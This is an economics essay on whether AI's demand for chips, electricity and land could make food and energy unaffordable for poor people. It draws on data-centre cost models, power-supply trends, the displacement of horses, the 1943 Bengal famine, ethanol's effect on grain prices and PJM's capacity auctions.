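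Trammell and Patel explain why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because importing machinery and know-how made their underused labour much more productive. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce is no longer an advantage. A country's income per person relative to other countries would then depend mainly on how much capital it owned at the start.

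Land and minerals would give some of these countries an income, and the Gulf states' oil already attracts data centres. But foreigners own much of the developing world's natural resources, including about half of South Africa's. A tax on resource rents is especially useful here, because a government can tax a mine or a field even if its owner lives abroad, and the owner can't move it.

A crowded country with few resources would have no such protection. If 100 people live on 50 units of land and each needs one unit, even a tax that takes all the rent would cover only half of what they need. They would have to earn the other half by selling something abroad or receive it from richer countries. Trammell and Patel think international redistribution would become more valuable than it is today, but they call the hope of achieving it utopian.

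Limits on AI in rich countries might not help these people either. If the United States stopped building data centres, companies could build them elsewhere and buy the same fuel on world markets. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by banning chip exports to countries without similar laws. This could ease competition for fuel, but it would make it harder for poor countries to use AI to produce their own food and energy more cheaply.

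## Whether chips, energy or land limits AI, and how far supply can grow

Smith's optimism depends on chips staying expensive, whereas Barnett expects machines to multiply until land and energy limit their growth. Current costs support Smith's view, but they are weaker evidence about the future than he suggests.

### What AI computing costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* models a typical American AI data centre with 1 gigawatt (GW, a million kilowatts) of computing equipment. The centre would cost $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the construction cost over the life of the equipment, with a return for investors, brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. The table combines Epoch's published totals with the electricity bill implied by its assumptions.

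| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking, buildings and substations | $2.5 billion | 29% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water and land | $0.3 billion | 4% |

The shares depend on how long the equipment lasts. If companies had to replace it after three years, the total would be about $13 billion, and electricity would make up less than 5 per cent of that.

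Electricity is a small share of a data centre's cost, so its price barely affects how much AI companies want to buy. If the price rose tenfold, the data centre's total cost would rise by about 63 per cent, while a household would pay ten times as much for the same electricity. Land is an even smaller share of the company's costs.

### What Rock's Law can tell us

An expensive chip factory can still make cheap computing if its chips are good enough, so the rising cost of factories (Rock's Law) doesn't by itself mean that computing will stay scarce. Smith cited that cost, along with flat energy prices, as evidence that chips will keep AI scarce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, which covers 500 systems built since 2019, finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year. At those rates, performance grows about 40-fold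 in four years and hardware cost grows 16-fold, so a dollar buys about 2.5 times as much computing. Under Rock's Law, the cost of a factory doubles over the same period.

Flat energy prices are also weak evidence, because AI used very little of the world's energy during the period Smith describes. They suggest that supply kept up with demand then, but they don't show what would happen if AI used a large share.

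Rock's Law helps explain why chip supply responds slowly. Few companies can afford a leading factory, and a new one takes years to build. In the meantime, a shortage of chips can leave a lot of work for people. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once if they used the most capable models. That is far fewer than the world's more than three billion workers, even if the agents work around the clock. But the same memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models.

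### Memory or electricity

High-bandwidth memory, which holds data next to the processor, is the tightest limit on chip production in 2026. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

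Others consider electricity the tighter limit. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI itself warned in 2025 that AI supercomputers might run short of power by 2030, although companies could probably get the chips and capital they needed. By December 2025, Epoch was arguing that power was "less of a bottleneck than you think".

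Chips and electricity can both limit AI at the same time, in different places. The memory shortage restricts how many chips the world can make, while a slow grid connection can stop a company from switching on the chips it has. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* finds that planned American power stations look sufficient on paper and that generation capacity isn't the critical bottleneck. The IEA reports that developers facing slow grid connections are building their own gas power stations, but gas turbines are also in short supply.

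Chip rental prices don't show which limit matters more. Nvidia's H100 chip cost 35 per cent more to rent than at the start of 2026, and even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But the rent also covers the chip's electricity and the building that houses it, so a shortage of electricity or buildings could also have raised the price.

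The shortage of chips may already be easing. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Part of it came from new American export rules, which left Asian data centres without the Chinese customers they had expected, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Even so, the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, cost $7.19 an hour to rent, up from $4.55 a year earlier.

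### What AI owners can pay for electricity

A chip shortage limits how much electricity AI can use, but it also makes each working chip more valuable, so its owner will pay more to keep it running.

The rental price of an H100 chip gives a rough idea of how much its owner could pay for electricity. On 28 November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, ran 200,000 chips on 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. If an H100 uses that much power, it earns $2.95 / 1.5, or about $1.97, per kilowatt-hour (kWh). An owner who has already paid for the chip is better off running it as long as electricity and other running costs stay below $1.97 per kWh.

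Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the average American electricity price over the past quarter-century at roughly 15 to 20 cents per kWh. The chip's owner could pay $1.97, about ten times as much. An average American household uses 29 kWh a day. That costs $4.35 to $5.80 at average prices and would cost $57 at the price the chip's owner could pay.

A company deciding whether to buy new chips couldn't pay as much for electricity, because it would also have to pay for the hardware. In Epoch's model, everything except electricity costs about $1.12 for each kWh used. If new chips earned $1.97 per kWh, the company could pay up to 85 cents per kWh for electricity and still break even. This is a rough estimate, since the model uses newer chips than the H100 and not every chip has a paying customer every hour.

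The rental price of the B300 chip shows how scarcity raises the most an owner could pay for electricity. If each chip uses 3.5 kilowatts in total, its owner earned $1.30 in rent per kilowatt-hour a year ago and $2.05 in late November, although the chip used no more electricity. If chips became plentiful, the rent earned per kilowatt-hour would fall, but AI could use far more electricity in total.

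A chip shortage therefore protects households only as long as there is enough electricity for the chips that exist. In the earlier example, a country generates 100 units of electricity, people need 60, and a shortage of chips limits AI to 30. If a winter storm cuts generation to 80, somebody has to give up 10 units. If electricity goes to the highest bidders, it will be people who can't match AI owners' bids. Fixed household tariffs can delay this. The IEA suggests faster grid connections for data centres that agree to use less power when supplies are short. Those data centres would then give up the 10 units first.

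### How long growth could continue

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That averages 55 GW, about a fifteenth of the 800 GW that all human bodies use. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent that year, and AI-focused centres' use grew by 50 per cent. It grew even though the IEA says energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. People now use AI for more tasks, and some tasks, such as making videos, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

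Electricity generation, sunlight and heat give a sense of how far such growth could go. The world generates roughly 32,000 TWh of electricity a year, about 66 times what data centres used in 2025. Sunlight reaches the world's land at an average rate of about 27,000 terawatts (TW, a thousand GW), and 1 per cent of that is 270 TW. All the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, points out that this would warm the planet even if the electricity came from nuclear fusion. Around 2,000 TW of extra heat would have about the same immediate warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

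The table gives the number of years it would take data centres to reach each level from their 2025 use.

| Annual growth | World electricity output today | 1% of sunlight on land | Heat equivalent to doubling carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 27 | 54 | 67 |
| 50% | 10 | 21 | 26 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 | 15 |

The fastest rate has some basis, since Ostrovsky says data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. But nobody has shown that such growth could last for decades. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of about 14 per cent a year, and says equipment shortages make faster growth less likely before then. It sees more room for rapid growth after 2030, once investment has relieved those shortages.

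### How supply could respond

For now, supply has plenty of room to grow. China connected 429 GW of generating capacity to its grid in 2024, 83 per cent of it wind and solar, according to figures cited by Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar produce much less than their full capacity on average, but even at a fifth of it, China's new wind and solar would supply about 71 GW, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The United States added only about a tenth as much capacity as China, so its slower growth partly reflects what it chose to build and permit.

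Solar power has also become cheap. According to a blog post by mariohsouto (2026), the average cost of power from large solar farms fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, to 4.3 cents per kWh. AI owners could pay far more than that, so there is a strong incentive to build more solar farms. The main difficulty is supplying data centres at night, because current batteries run down after a few hours.

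Gas power can be added quickly in some places. Ostrovsky reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and the IEA estimates that a data centre with its own gas power station needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses, to guarantee a reliable supply. Gas also heats homes, and The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that American gas production would have to grow by 10 to 20 per cent to meet the new demand, with export terminals adding about as much demand again. It describes the increase as technically feasible and regulation as the main obstacle.

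Nuclear power is a slower option. Conditional agreements between data-centre operators and planned small reactors grew from 25 GW to 45 GW in about a year, according to Development Docket's *IEA* (2026). Together, these reactors could supply most of the electricity that data centres used in 2025, but the agreements don't guarantee that companies will build them.

Data centres could also make better use of existing power stations, many of which sit idle except when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 GW if American data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25 per cent. He expects American supply to keep up with demand, although data centres there could need 100 GW by 2030.

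Investors don't seem to expect AI to make energy permanently scarce worldwide. If they did, the owners of energy should have gained value more widely. The IEA found that since the launch of ChatGPT, AI demand has raised the value of companies that make turbines and electrical equipment, but not of energy companies in general.

In a model described by HEC Paris, if no new power stations are built, data centres raise wholesale electricity prices by 20 to 40 per cent in the worst-affected areas, which are Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas. That would hurt poor households, but it would be far from making life unaffordable for most people.

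### Land for power and land for food

Solar farms for data centres would at first need very little land. If panels cover half of a site and turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, each square metre of the site supplies about 18 watts on average. At that rate, powering every data centre in 2025 would have taken about 3,100 square kilometres. Matching the world's electricity output would take about 200,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Great Britain, and much of that could be desert.

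Reaching 270 TW with solar farms would take about 15 million square kilometres, nearly as much as the world's cropland. Solar farms on that scale would almost certainly compete with food production for land.

Food needs so much land because crops capture sunlight very inefficiently. The world has about 2,000 square metres (half an acre) of cropland per person, not counting pasture. That land receives an average of 360 kilowatts of sunlight, while the body it helps feed runs on 0.1 kilowatts. A solar farm on the same land could supply 36 kilowatts, enough to run 24 of Colossus's chips.

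Colossus's total implies a hardware cost of $35,000 per chip, so the hardware for those chips would cost about $840,000. Half an acre of Montana pasture costs about $500. If the price of the land rose a hundredfold, the increase would equal only about 6 per cent of the hardware cost. The company could therefore easily outbid a farmer, but it would have no reason to unless it had spare chips.

People could also produce food with much less land. Some companies grow edible microbes on hydrogen made by splitting water with electricity. If such a process turned a tenth of its electricity into food energy, one person's food would need 1 kilowatt of continuous power, from about 56 square metres of solar farm instead of 2,000 square metres of cropland.

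However, the price of that food would depend on the price of electricity. The 24 kWh needed to feed one person each day would cost about $1 at the average cost of solar power, but $47 if the price rose to the $1.97 per kWh that an H100 earns. Feeding everyone this way would take about 8,000 GW, more than twice the world's current electricity output. The technology would reduce competition for land, but people would need secure access to electricity.

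### Computing in space

Several companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where they would take no land from farms. Sunlight above the atmosphere is about 7.5 times as strong as the average on the ground, and some orbits are almost always in the light. The computers would release their heat into space and send only data to Earth, which would avoid the warming that Pueyo describes. Beaming solar power from space to computers on Earth would still cause that warming.

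The main obstacle to running AI chips in orbit is the cost of launching the equipment. Suppose a chip that uses 1.5 kilowatts needs 20 kilograms of equipment, including solar panels and radiators, and launching a kilogram costs $1,500. The launch would then cost $30,000. Over five years, the chip would use about 66,000 kWh, which would cost about $5,500 on Earth at the price in Epoch's model. Leaving aside the cost of the panels and other equipment, orbit would be worthwhile only if electricity on Earth cost at least 46 cents per kWh.

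In the long run, the option of computing in orbit would limit how much AI companies bid for power on Earth. At these launch costs, the limit is still two or three times what American households usually pay. If launch costs fell tenfold, the limit would be below 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and AI could grow in space without making electricity on Earth expensive. Moving a large share of computing into orbit would take many launches, though, so a sudden shortage could still raise prices above the limit for years.

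### Temporary shortages and permanent limits

Investment can end the shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections within years, although permits and new factories may take most of a decade. It can't increase the amount of land on Earth or the sunlight that reaches it. Pueyo expects superintelligence to loosen many other constraints, for instance by recovering scattered minerals, but this takes energy. He therefore thinks that energy could end up limiting everything, and that rapid growth might soon use up any extra resources that new technology made available.

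Smith's argument is strongest for the next few years, when chips will probably remain the largest cost of AI. The memory shortage and Rock's Law give little reason to expect chips to stay scarce once AI has helped build more factories, so his long-run case depends on legal limits.

Barnett gives a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. Data centres' power use would have to grow much faster than it has as a whole for land and energy shortages to cause this. At 17 per cent growth a year, data centres would use about 1,280 GW after 20 years, roughly a third of today's world electricity output. At 50 per cent, they would use about 184 TW, or 0.7 per cent of the sunlight that reaches land, and could compete with farms for land on a large scale. His 100-year forecast doesn't require faster growth, because even at 17 per cent a year data centres would pass all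 three yardsticks in the table well before then. Wages could also fall sooner because, as Barnett also argues, there could be too few factories and too little infrastructure for a suddenly larger workforce.

A temporary shortage could still do great harm if demand grew much faster than supply. Suppose a country generates 100 units of electricity a year and AI uses 5 of them. If AI's use doubles each year while generation grows by 3 per cent, after four years AI would use 80 of about 113 units, leaving people with 33 instead of the 95 they had at the start. New power stations might end the shortage two years later, but people would have too little electricity until then.

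## Past cases in which richer buyers priced others out

Past cases offer some evidence on whether markets would let people go without in such a shortage. Machines have displaced horses, labourers have starved during a wartime boom, and motorists using biofuel have competed with the poor for grain. But some basic goods have become cheaper over a century of growing demand.

### Horses and their upkeep

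The United States had about 20 million horses in the early 1910s and about 4.5 million by 1959. Cars, trucks and tractors had taken over most of their work, so owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter. The number has since risen to between six and seven million, largely because people enjoy riding.

An owner has reason to keep a working horse only while it earns more than its upkeep, so the horse's survival depends on the ratio of its earnings to its upkeep, a measure much like affordability. Suppose a horse earns $1.50 a day pulling a cart and costs $1 to keep: 30 cents for feed, 30 for the stable and 40 for care. The ratio is 1.5. If vans halve the price of haulage, it falls to 0.75. Tabarrok attributes the decline of horses to a fall in their earnings, because engines made food and transport so cheap that the same output no longer paid for a horse's upkeep.

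Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, attributes the decline to the cost of keeping horses. Feed became cheaper, but city land for stables and labor to care for the animals became scarce, and both were worth more in other uses. If feed falls to 20 cents while the stable rises to 60 and care to 90, upkeep is $1.70. The ratio is then 0.88 even at the old price of haulage, and 0.44 at the new one.

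Neither writer gives the historical prices needed to determine how much each change mattered. Most American horses worked on farms, where stabling was cheap, so falling earnings probably explain more of the decline there. Smith's account fits the cities better.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but Ricardo's theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for a worker's upkeep. Owners stopped paying for a horse's upkeep when it cost more than the horse's work was worth.

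Earlier machines had increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways took over long-distance transport in England. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in England kept growing throughout the century. The number working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Locomotives could do only one of the horse's jobs, and by doing it cheaply they created more of the others, whereas motor vehicles could do nearly all of them.

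For seventy years, an optimist could have cited rising horse employment as evidence that engines didn't threaten horses. That is a reason for caution about Tabarrok's use of two centuries of rising wages as evidence that human workers aren't threatened.

Tabarrok replies more directly that people differ from horses in three ways. First, he says, engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, so horses had nothing to specialise in, whereas AI's lead over people will vary by task. If an AI could replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, a person working as an economist would free AI to write software, where it achieves far more. Second, people can use new technology, as farmers did when they bought tractors. Third, people own the AIs, so they may spend much of the new income on things that other people make, whereas the gains from mechanised farming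 were mostly spent on things that horses couldn't provide.

Uneven abilities would leave people with something to sell, but Tabarrok accepts that its price could fall by more than their output rises. His worst case is reasonably expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would take many jobs without adding much to technology or incomes. His reply is also about what people earn, so it does little to rule out land and energy becoming more expensive, which is how Smith thinks horses lost their place in cities. People as a group own the AIs, but a person with no shares and no customers is in much the same position as the horses.

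The economist John Horton blames the horses' extreme specialisation, since they could only push and pull. He thinks highly skilled people are more like horses in this respect than low-skilled people, whose jobs mix several kinds of work. That is somewhat reassuring about today's AI, but AGI with robots could by definition do all of those kinds of work. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, accepts that AI would do all the work if it became a perfect substitute for human labour and was at all cheaper, but he doubts that it will ever be such a close substitute.

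### Bengal in 1943

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* also mentions two cases in which people lost out to richer buyers far away. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves local households short. But farms hold much of that water through old legal rights, so they didn't have to outbid anyone for it. Growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

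The figures are much better for the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official inquiry put deaths at about 1.5 million. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and famines*, calculates that the inquiry's own method gives about 3 million.

Sen argues that people starved because they could no longer buy food, not because Bengal had run out of it. A group that sells *q* units of something at a price *p* can buy at most *qp*/*f* units of food, where *f* is the price of one unit of food. For a labourer, *q* is the number of days worked and *p* is the daily wage. Dividing *qp*/*f* by the amount of food a person needs gives affordability for someone who buys nothing else. Affordability can fall because there is less work, pay is lower or food is more expensive.

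For farm labourers in Birbhum, a district in western Bengal, the price of food changed most. The table gives Sen's figures as percentages of their level in December 1941.

| Month | Daily wage | Price of rice | Rice that a day's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| September 1942 | 100 | 114 | 88 |
| November 1942 | 84 | 221 | 38 |
| January 1943 | 135 | 193 | 70 |
| May 1943 | 135 | 557 | 24 |
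| August 1943 | 168 | 536 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 186 | 236 | 79 |

In May 1943, the wage of rural labourers in Bengal was 35 per cent higher than at the start but bought only a quarter as much rice. Sen calls this a "boom famine". The government paid for the war largely by printing money, and people in the army, construction and war industries had more to spend on food. Farmers and traders saw prices rising and held back stocks. Other provinces had banned grain exports, so their cheaper rice couldn't bring down the price in Bengal. Rural wages adjusted slowly because prices had been stable for decades. Labourers also earned much of their income at planting and harvest, and the price of rice tripled between one season and the next.

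Families who grew rice were much less likely to become destitute than those who had to buy it. A survey of 386 villages found that 1.3 per cent of peasant and sharecropping families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6 per cent of farm labourers' families and 9.6 per cent of fishing families.

Barbers in Bengal also suffered: by the summer of 1943, a haircut in one Birbhum market bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941. As distress spread, villagers spent less on luxuries such as fish and milk, which put more sellers out of work. Imas and others hope that people will earn a living from services that customers want a human to provide. But such work, like barbering in Bengal, depends on customers having money left after buying food.

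The authorities protected Calcutta's food supply because they wanted its war industries to keep running. With government support, employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their families. This harmed the countryside, where the government bought rice at market prices from March 1943. Sen reports that rural prices then rose very sharply.

Land gave its owners in Bengal only partial protection. Ó Gráda (2010) reports in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* that 1.7 million land transfers took place in 1943, and that 23 per cent of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. Land prices had risen somewhat since 1939, but rice prices had risen much more, so selling a field bought less food than before. Many Bengali families sold at a poor price because they were hungry, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz worried that people would sell their land because AI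 systems could offer so much for it.

### How much rice Bengal had

Sen estimates that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Bowbrick, a long-standing and combative critic of Sen, rejects both comparisons in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi's Paper* (2026). He argues that the official figure for the 1941 harvest was far too low, and that the supply in 1943 may have been less than half of what Sen claimed.

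Ó Gráda takes a position between them. He thinks the shortfall was real, although nobody can now say how large it was, and that hoarding was a minor cause. In August 1943, officials searched homes and businesses across Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found enough food for about a month. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice.

The pattern of deaths nevertheless supports Sen's argument that being able to buy food mattered a great deal, even if he underestimated the shortage. The harvest had failed worst in the west, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in the east. Many eastern districts couldn't feed themselves even in normal years, and prices rose most there.

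More food was available outside Bengal. In early June 1943, a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) cost 30.5 rupees in one Bengali market and 6.25 rupees in Sind, on the other side of India. Ó Gráda blames the famine mainly on wartime priorities, because the war cabinet in London would not divert enough ships to bring in grain. Sen also accepts that ending the famine required a large public stock of food as well as more purchasing power for the poor. Giving poor people money alone would have helped them, but with little extra rice to buy, it would also have raised the price for everyone else.

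Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, where newspapers and elections force governments to act. Ó Gráda cites a study by Besley and Burgess, which found that Indian states provided more generous disaster relief where more people read newspapers and governments were more accountable to voters. In Bengal, wartime censorship weakened this protection. If AI made governments less dependent on their citizens, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, it could weaken this protection permanently.

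### Cars and grain

After 2005, motorists were the richer buyers of maize. An American law passed that year required fuel companies to use 7.5 billion gallons of ethanol, an alcohol made mostly from maize, by 2012, and later rules raised the target. Companies had to meet it even if maize became more expensive, so their demand responded little to the price. AI companies' demand for electricity and land might also respond little to price, but because these are such small shares of their costs.

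Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimate how the ethanol rules affected the prices of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. They use the weather and other past shocks to crop yields, because prices and harvests affect each other and comparing them directly would be misleading. A bad harvest runs down stocks and raises the price farmers expect next year, so farmers' response shows how supply depends on price.

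They find that the rules raised prices by about 30 per cent if all the maize used for ethanol was lost as food. Distillers can sell what remains of the grain as animal feed. If a third of the maize returns to the food supply this way, the increase is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 35 per cent. The working-paper version estimates that if none returns, food consumers lose $155 billion a year, or roughly $22 for each person then alive.

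The effect is large because supply and demand for staple foods barely respond to price. Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), in *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, estimate a supply elasticity of 0.11 and a demand elasticity of −0.05, meaning that people buy only 0.5 per cent fewer calories when prices rise by 10 per cent. If a new buyer takes a fraction *x* of the world's supply, the price rises by roughly

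*x* / (0.11 + 0.05).

A price rise of 30 per cent therefore corresponds to a buyer taking about 5 per cent of the calories from these crops. Farmers respond by producing 3.3 per cent more, and other buyers buy 1.5 per cent less.

Even an average reduction of 1.5 per cent can matter to the poorest buyers, who have the least room to cut back. Suppose a person has $2.20 a day and needs a bundle that costs $2, including $1.20 for staple foods. If local staple prices rise by 30 per cent, the bundle costs $2.36, and the person's affordability (income divided by the cost of the bundle) falls from 1.1 to 0.93.

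World food prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, and estimates of biofuels' contribution vary widely. The US government blamed them for 2 to 3 per cent of the increase. Donald Mitchell, an economist at the World Bank, attributed up to three-quarters of the rise since 2002 to biofuels and their consequences, including export bans and speculation. By another estimate, diverting cropland to ethanol added less than 10 per cent to the price of maize in 2007. These figures cover different foods, periods and causes, so they don't form a single range. Roberts and Schlenker's estimate isn't comparable either, because it measures the lasting effect of a given amount of ethanol rather than ethanol's share of a brief price spike.

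Their low elasticities also suggest that a small rise in demand could have raised rice prices sharply in Bengal. Bowbrick argues that extra spending by better-off workers can't explain the famine, since a tenth of the population eating a fifth more rice would have raised total demand by only 1.8 per cent. But supply can't respond between harvests, so with the same demand elasticity of −0.05, that increase would raise the price by about 40 per cent. A 5 per cent shortfall in supply would nearly triple it. The true effects were probably smaller, because poor Bengalis had no spare income and must have cut back more than this elasticity implies. These estimates suggest that a modest shortfall could have done more damage than the boom, although the boom helped determine who went hungry.

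If AI took land that produced a fifth of the world's staple calories and the elasticities stayed the same, the price would more than triple, while people's total consumption would fall by only about 6 per cent. This applies the estimates to a far larger change than those Berry and colleagues studied, and farmers would probably respond more strongly if they had decades to adjust. When ethanol raised demand for crops, farmers limited the price rise partly by planting more land, which would be harder if AI wanted the land itself.

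### Metals, food and land over the long run

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would not become scarcer. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in total in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but the metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

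Simon reasoned that high prices encourage people to find new deposits, use less or switch to other materials. Timing also helped him, because metals were expensive in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms. Ehrlich would have won the same bet from 2000 to 2010, when China's industrial growth drove prices up.

The real cost of 2,000 calories a day from maize, wheat, rice or soybeans has generally fallen since 1915, according to NBER's *Agricultural Commodities and the U.S. Ethanol Mandate* (2010). The world's population nearly quadrupled in that time, but harvests grew faster, mostly because farmers got more from each acre. This fall in food prices is the best historical reason to doubt that rising demand must make survival unaffordable, and it is the opposite of what Malthus's mechanism would predict.

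However, food can get cheaper while land gets more expensive. If harvests per acre quadruple while rent per acre triples, the land needed for a day's food costs a quarter less than before, but a person who needs land for a home pays three times as much for it. In most rich countries, real house prices have risen considerably since the mid-twentieth century, mainly because land has become more expensive. Miners can turn to poorer ores when the best run out, but nobody can create more city-centre land. Taller buildings and better transport only reduce the need for it.

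Demand for food also grew slowly enough for farmers to keep up. The world's population has never grown by much more than 2 per cent a year, whereas data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025. Better technology could still outpace AI's demand for land and energy, but a century of cheaper grain is weak evidence that it would when demand grows that fast.

Supply can catch up too late to prevent starvation. Bengal harvested a record rice crop at the end of 1943, after the worst of the starvation had passed. Until then, rice growers could eat from their own fields, and Calcutta's war workers could rely on their employers. Farm labourers had only their wages, which had fallen far behind what other buyers could pay, and most of them didn't get enough help in time.

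## What AI demand has done to prices so far

AI's demand for resources has already raised some of the prices people pay, but much less than the wartime boom raised the price of rice in Bengal. The evidence is strongest for electricity in the eastern United States and for memory chips.

### American electricity bills

The US government's Energy Information Administration puts the average household price of electricity at 16.5 cents per kWh in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025. It forecasts 18.2 cents for 2026 and 18.7 cents for 2027. In August 2026 households paid 36.5 per cent more than in August 2019, according to the Empire Center's *Energy Data Bulletin*.

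Most of that increase was general inflation. In July 2026, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported that the average price across all customers, including businesses, was only 3 per cent higher than in 2019 after adjusting for inflation (Utility Dive, 2026). Nearly all of that real increase came between 2024 and 2025, when the price rose by 2.6 per cent. Household rates have risen the most since 2019, by 33 per cent before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26 per cent for commercial customers and 27 per cent for industrial ones.

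Electricity prices have risen much more in some states than nationally. In February 2026 the average price for all customers was 9 per cent higher than a year earlier nationally, but 26.3 per cent higher in Virginia, 21.9 per cent in Ohio and 19.5 per cent in Pennsylvania, according to Facilities Dive (2026). Virginia has more data centres than any other state. However, a severe storm hit the eastern grid in late January, so these figures alone can't show how much data centres contributed.

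### How a capacity auction works

All three states belong to PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds capacity auctions, which pay power station owners to have their stations available in a future year, in addition to what they earn for the electricity they generate. The auctions also pay some large customers to cut their use when supplies are short.

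PJM first forecasts the highest demand in that year and adds a reserve. Owners then offer their capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every owner whose offer is accepted receives the same price, set by the most expensive capacity needed. Electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

Suppose a small region has three groups of power stations. The first offers 60 megawatts (MW) at $20 per MW per day, the second 35 MW at $50 and the third 10 MW at $200. If the region needs 90 MW, the price is $50 and customers pay $4,500 a day. If new data centres raise the requirement to 100 MW, the price is $200. The original customers still need 90 MW, but now pay $18,000 a day for it. An 11 per cent increase in demand has quadrupled their cost. (In PJM's real auctions, the amount it buys falls somewhat as the price rises, which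 softens the effect.)

PJM's prices have jumped in much the same way. The table shows clearing prices from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It also shows PJM's simulations of what the price would have been without a temporary cap, from OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. The last column shows the share of the total cost that PJM's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centres. The first three shares are calculated from its published totals.

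| Year of supply (June to May) | Price per MW per day | Price without the cap | Share due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no cap | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 38% |

The monitor calculates these shares by comparing each auction's results with what they would have been without existing and forecast data centres. Monitoring Analytics (2026) finds that data centres added $6.5 billion for 2027/28, an increase of 65.5 per cent. For 2028/29, they accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres added $29.4 billion over all four auctions, or 46 per cent of the total.

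The share has fallen since 2025/26 partly because the cap stopped prices from rising further. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, an opinion newsletter by Phillips, reports that the 2028/29 auction would have cost $29.7 billion in PJM's simulation without the cap.

These totals overstate what customers pay directly, because some suppliers own power stations or have long-term contracts and so, according to PJM (2026), aren't exposed to the auction price. The monitor's comparison may also exaggerate the effect of data centres. If nobody had expected them, owners might have closed more old power stations, and the price without data centres would then have been higher than the monitor estimated.

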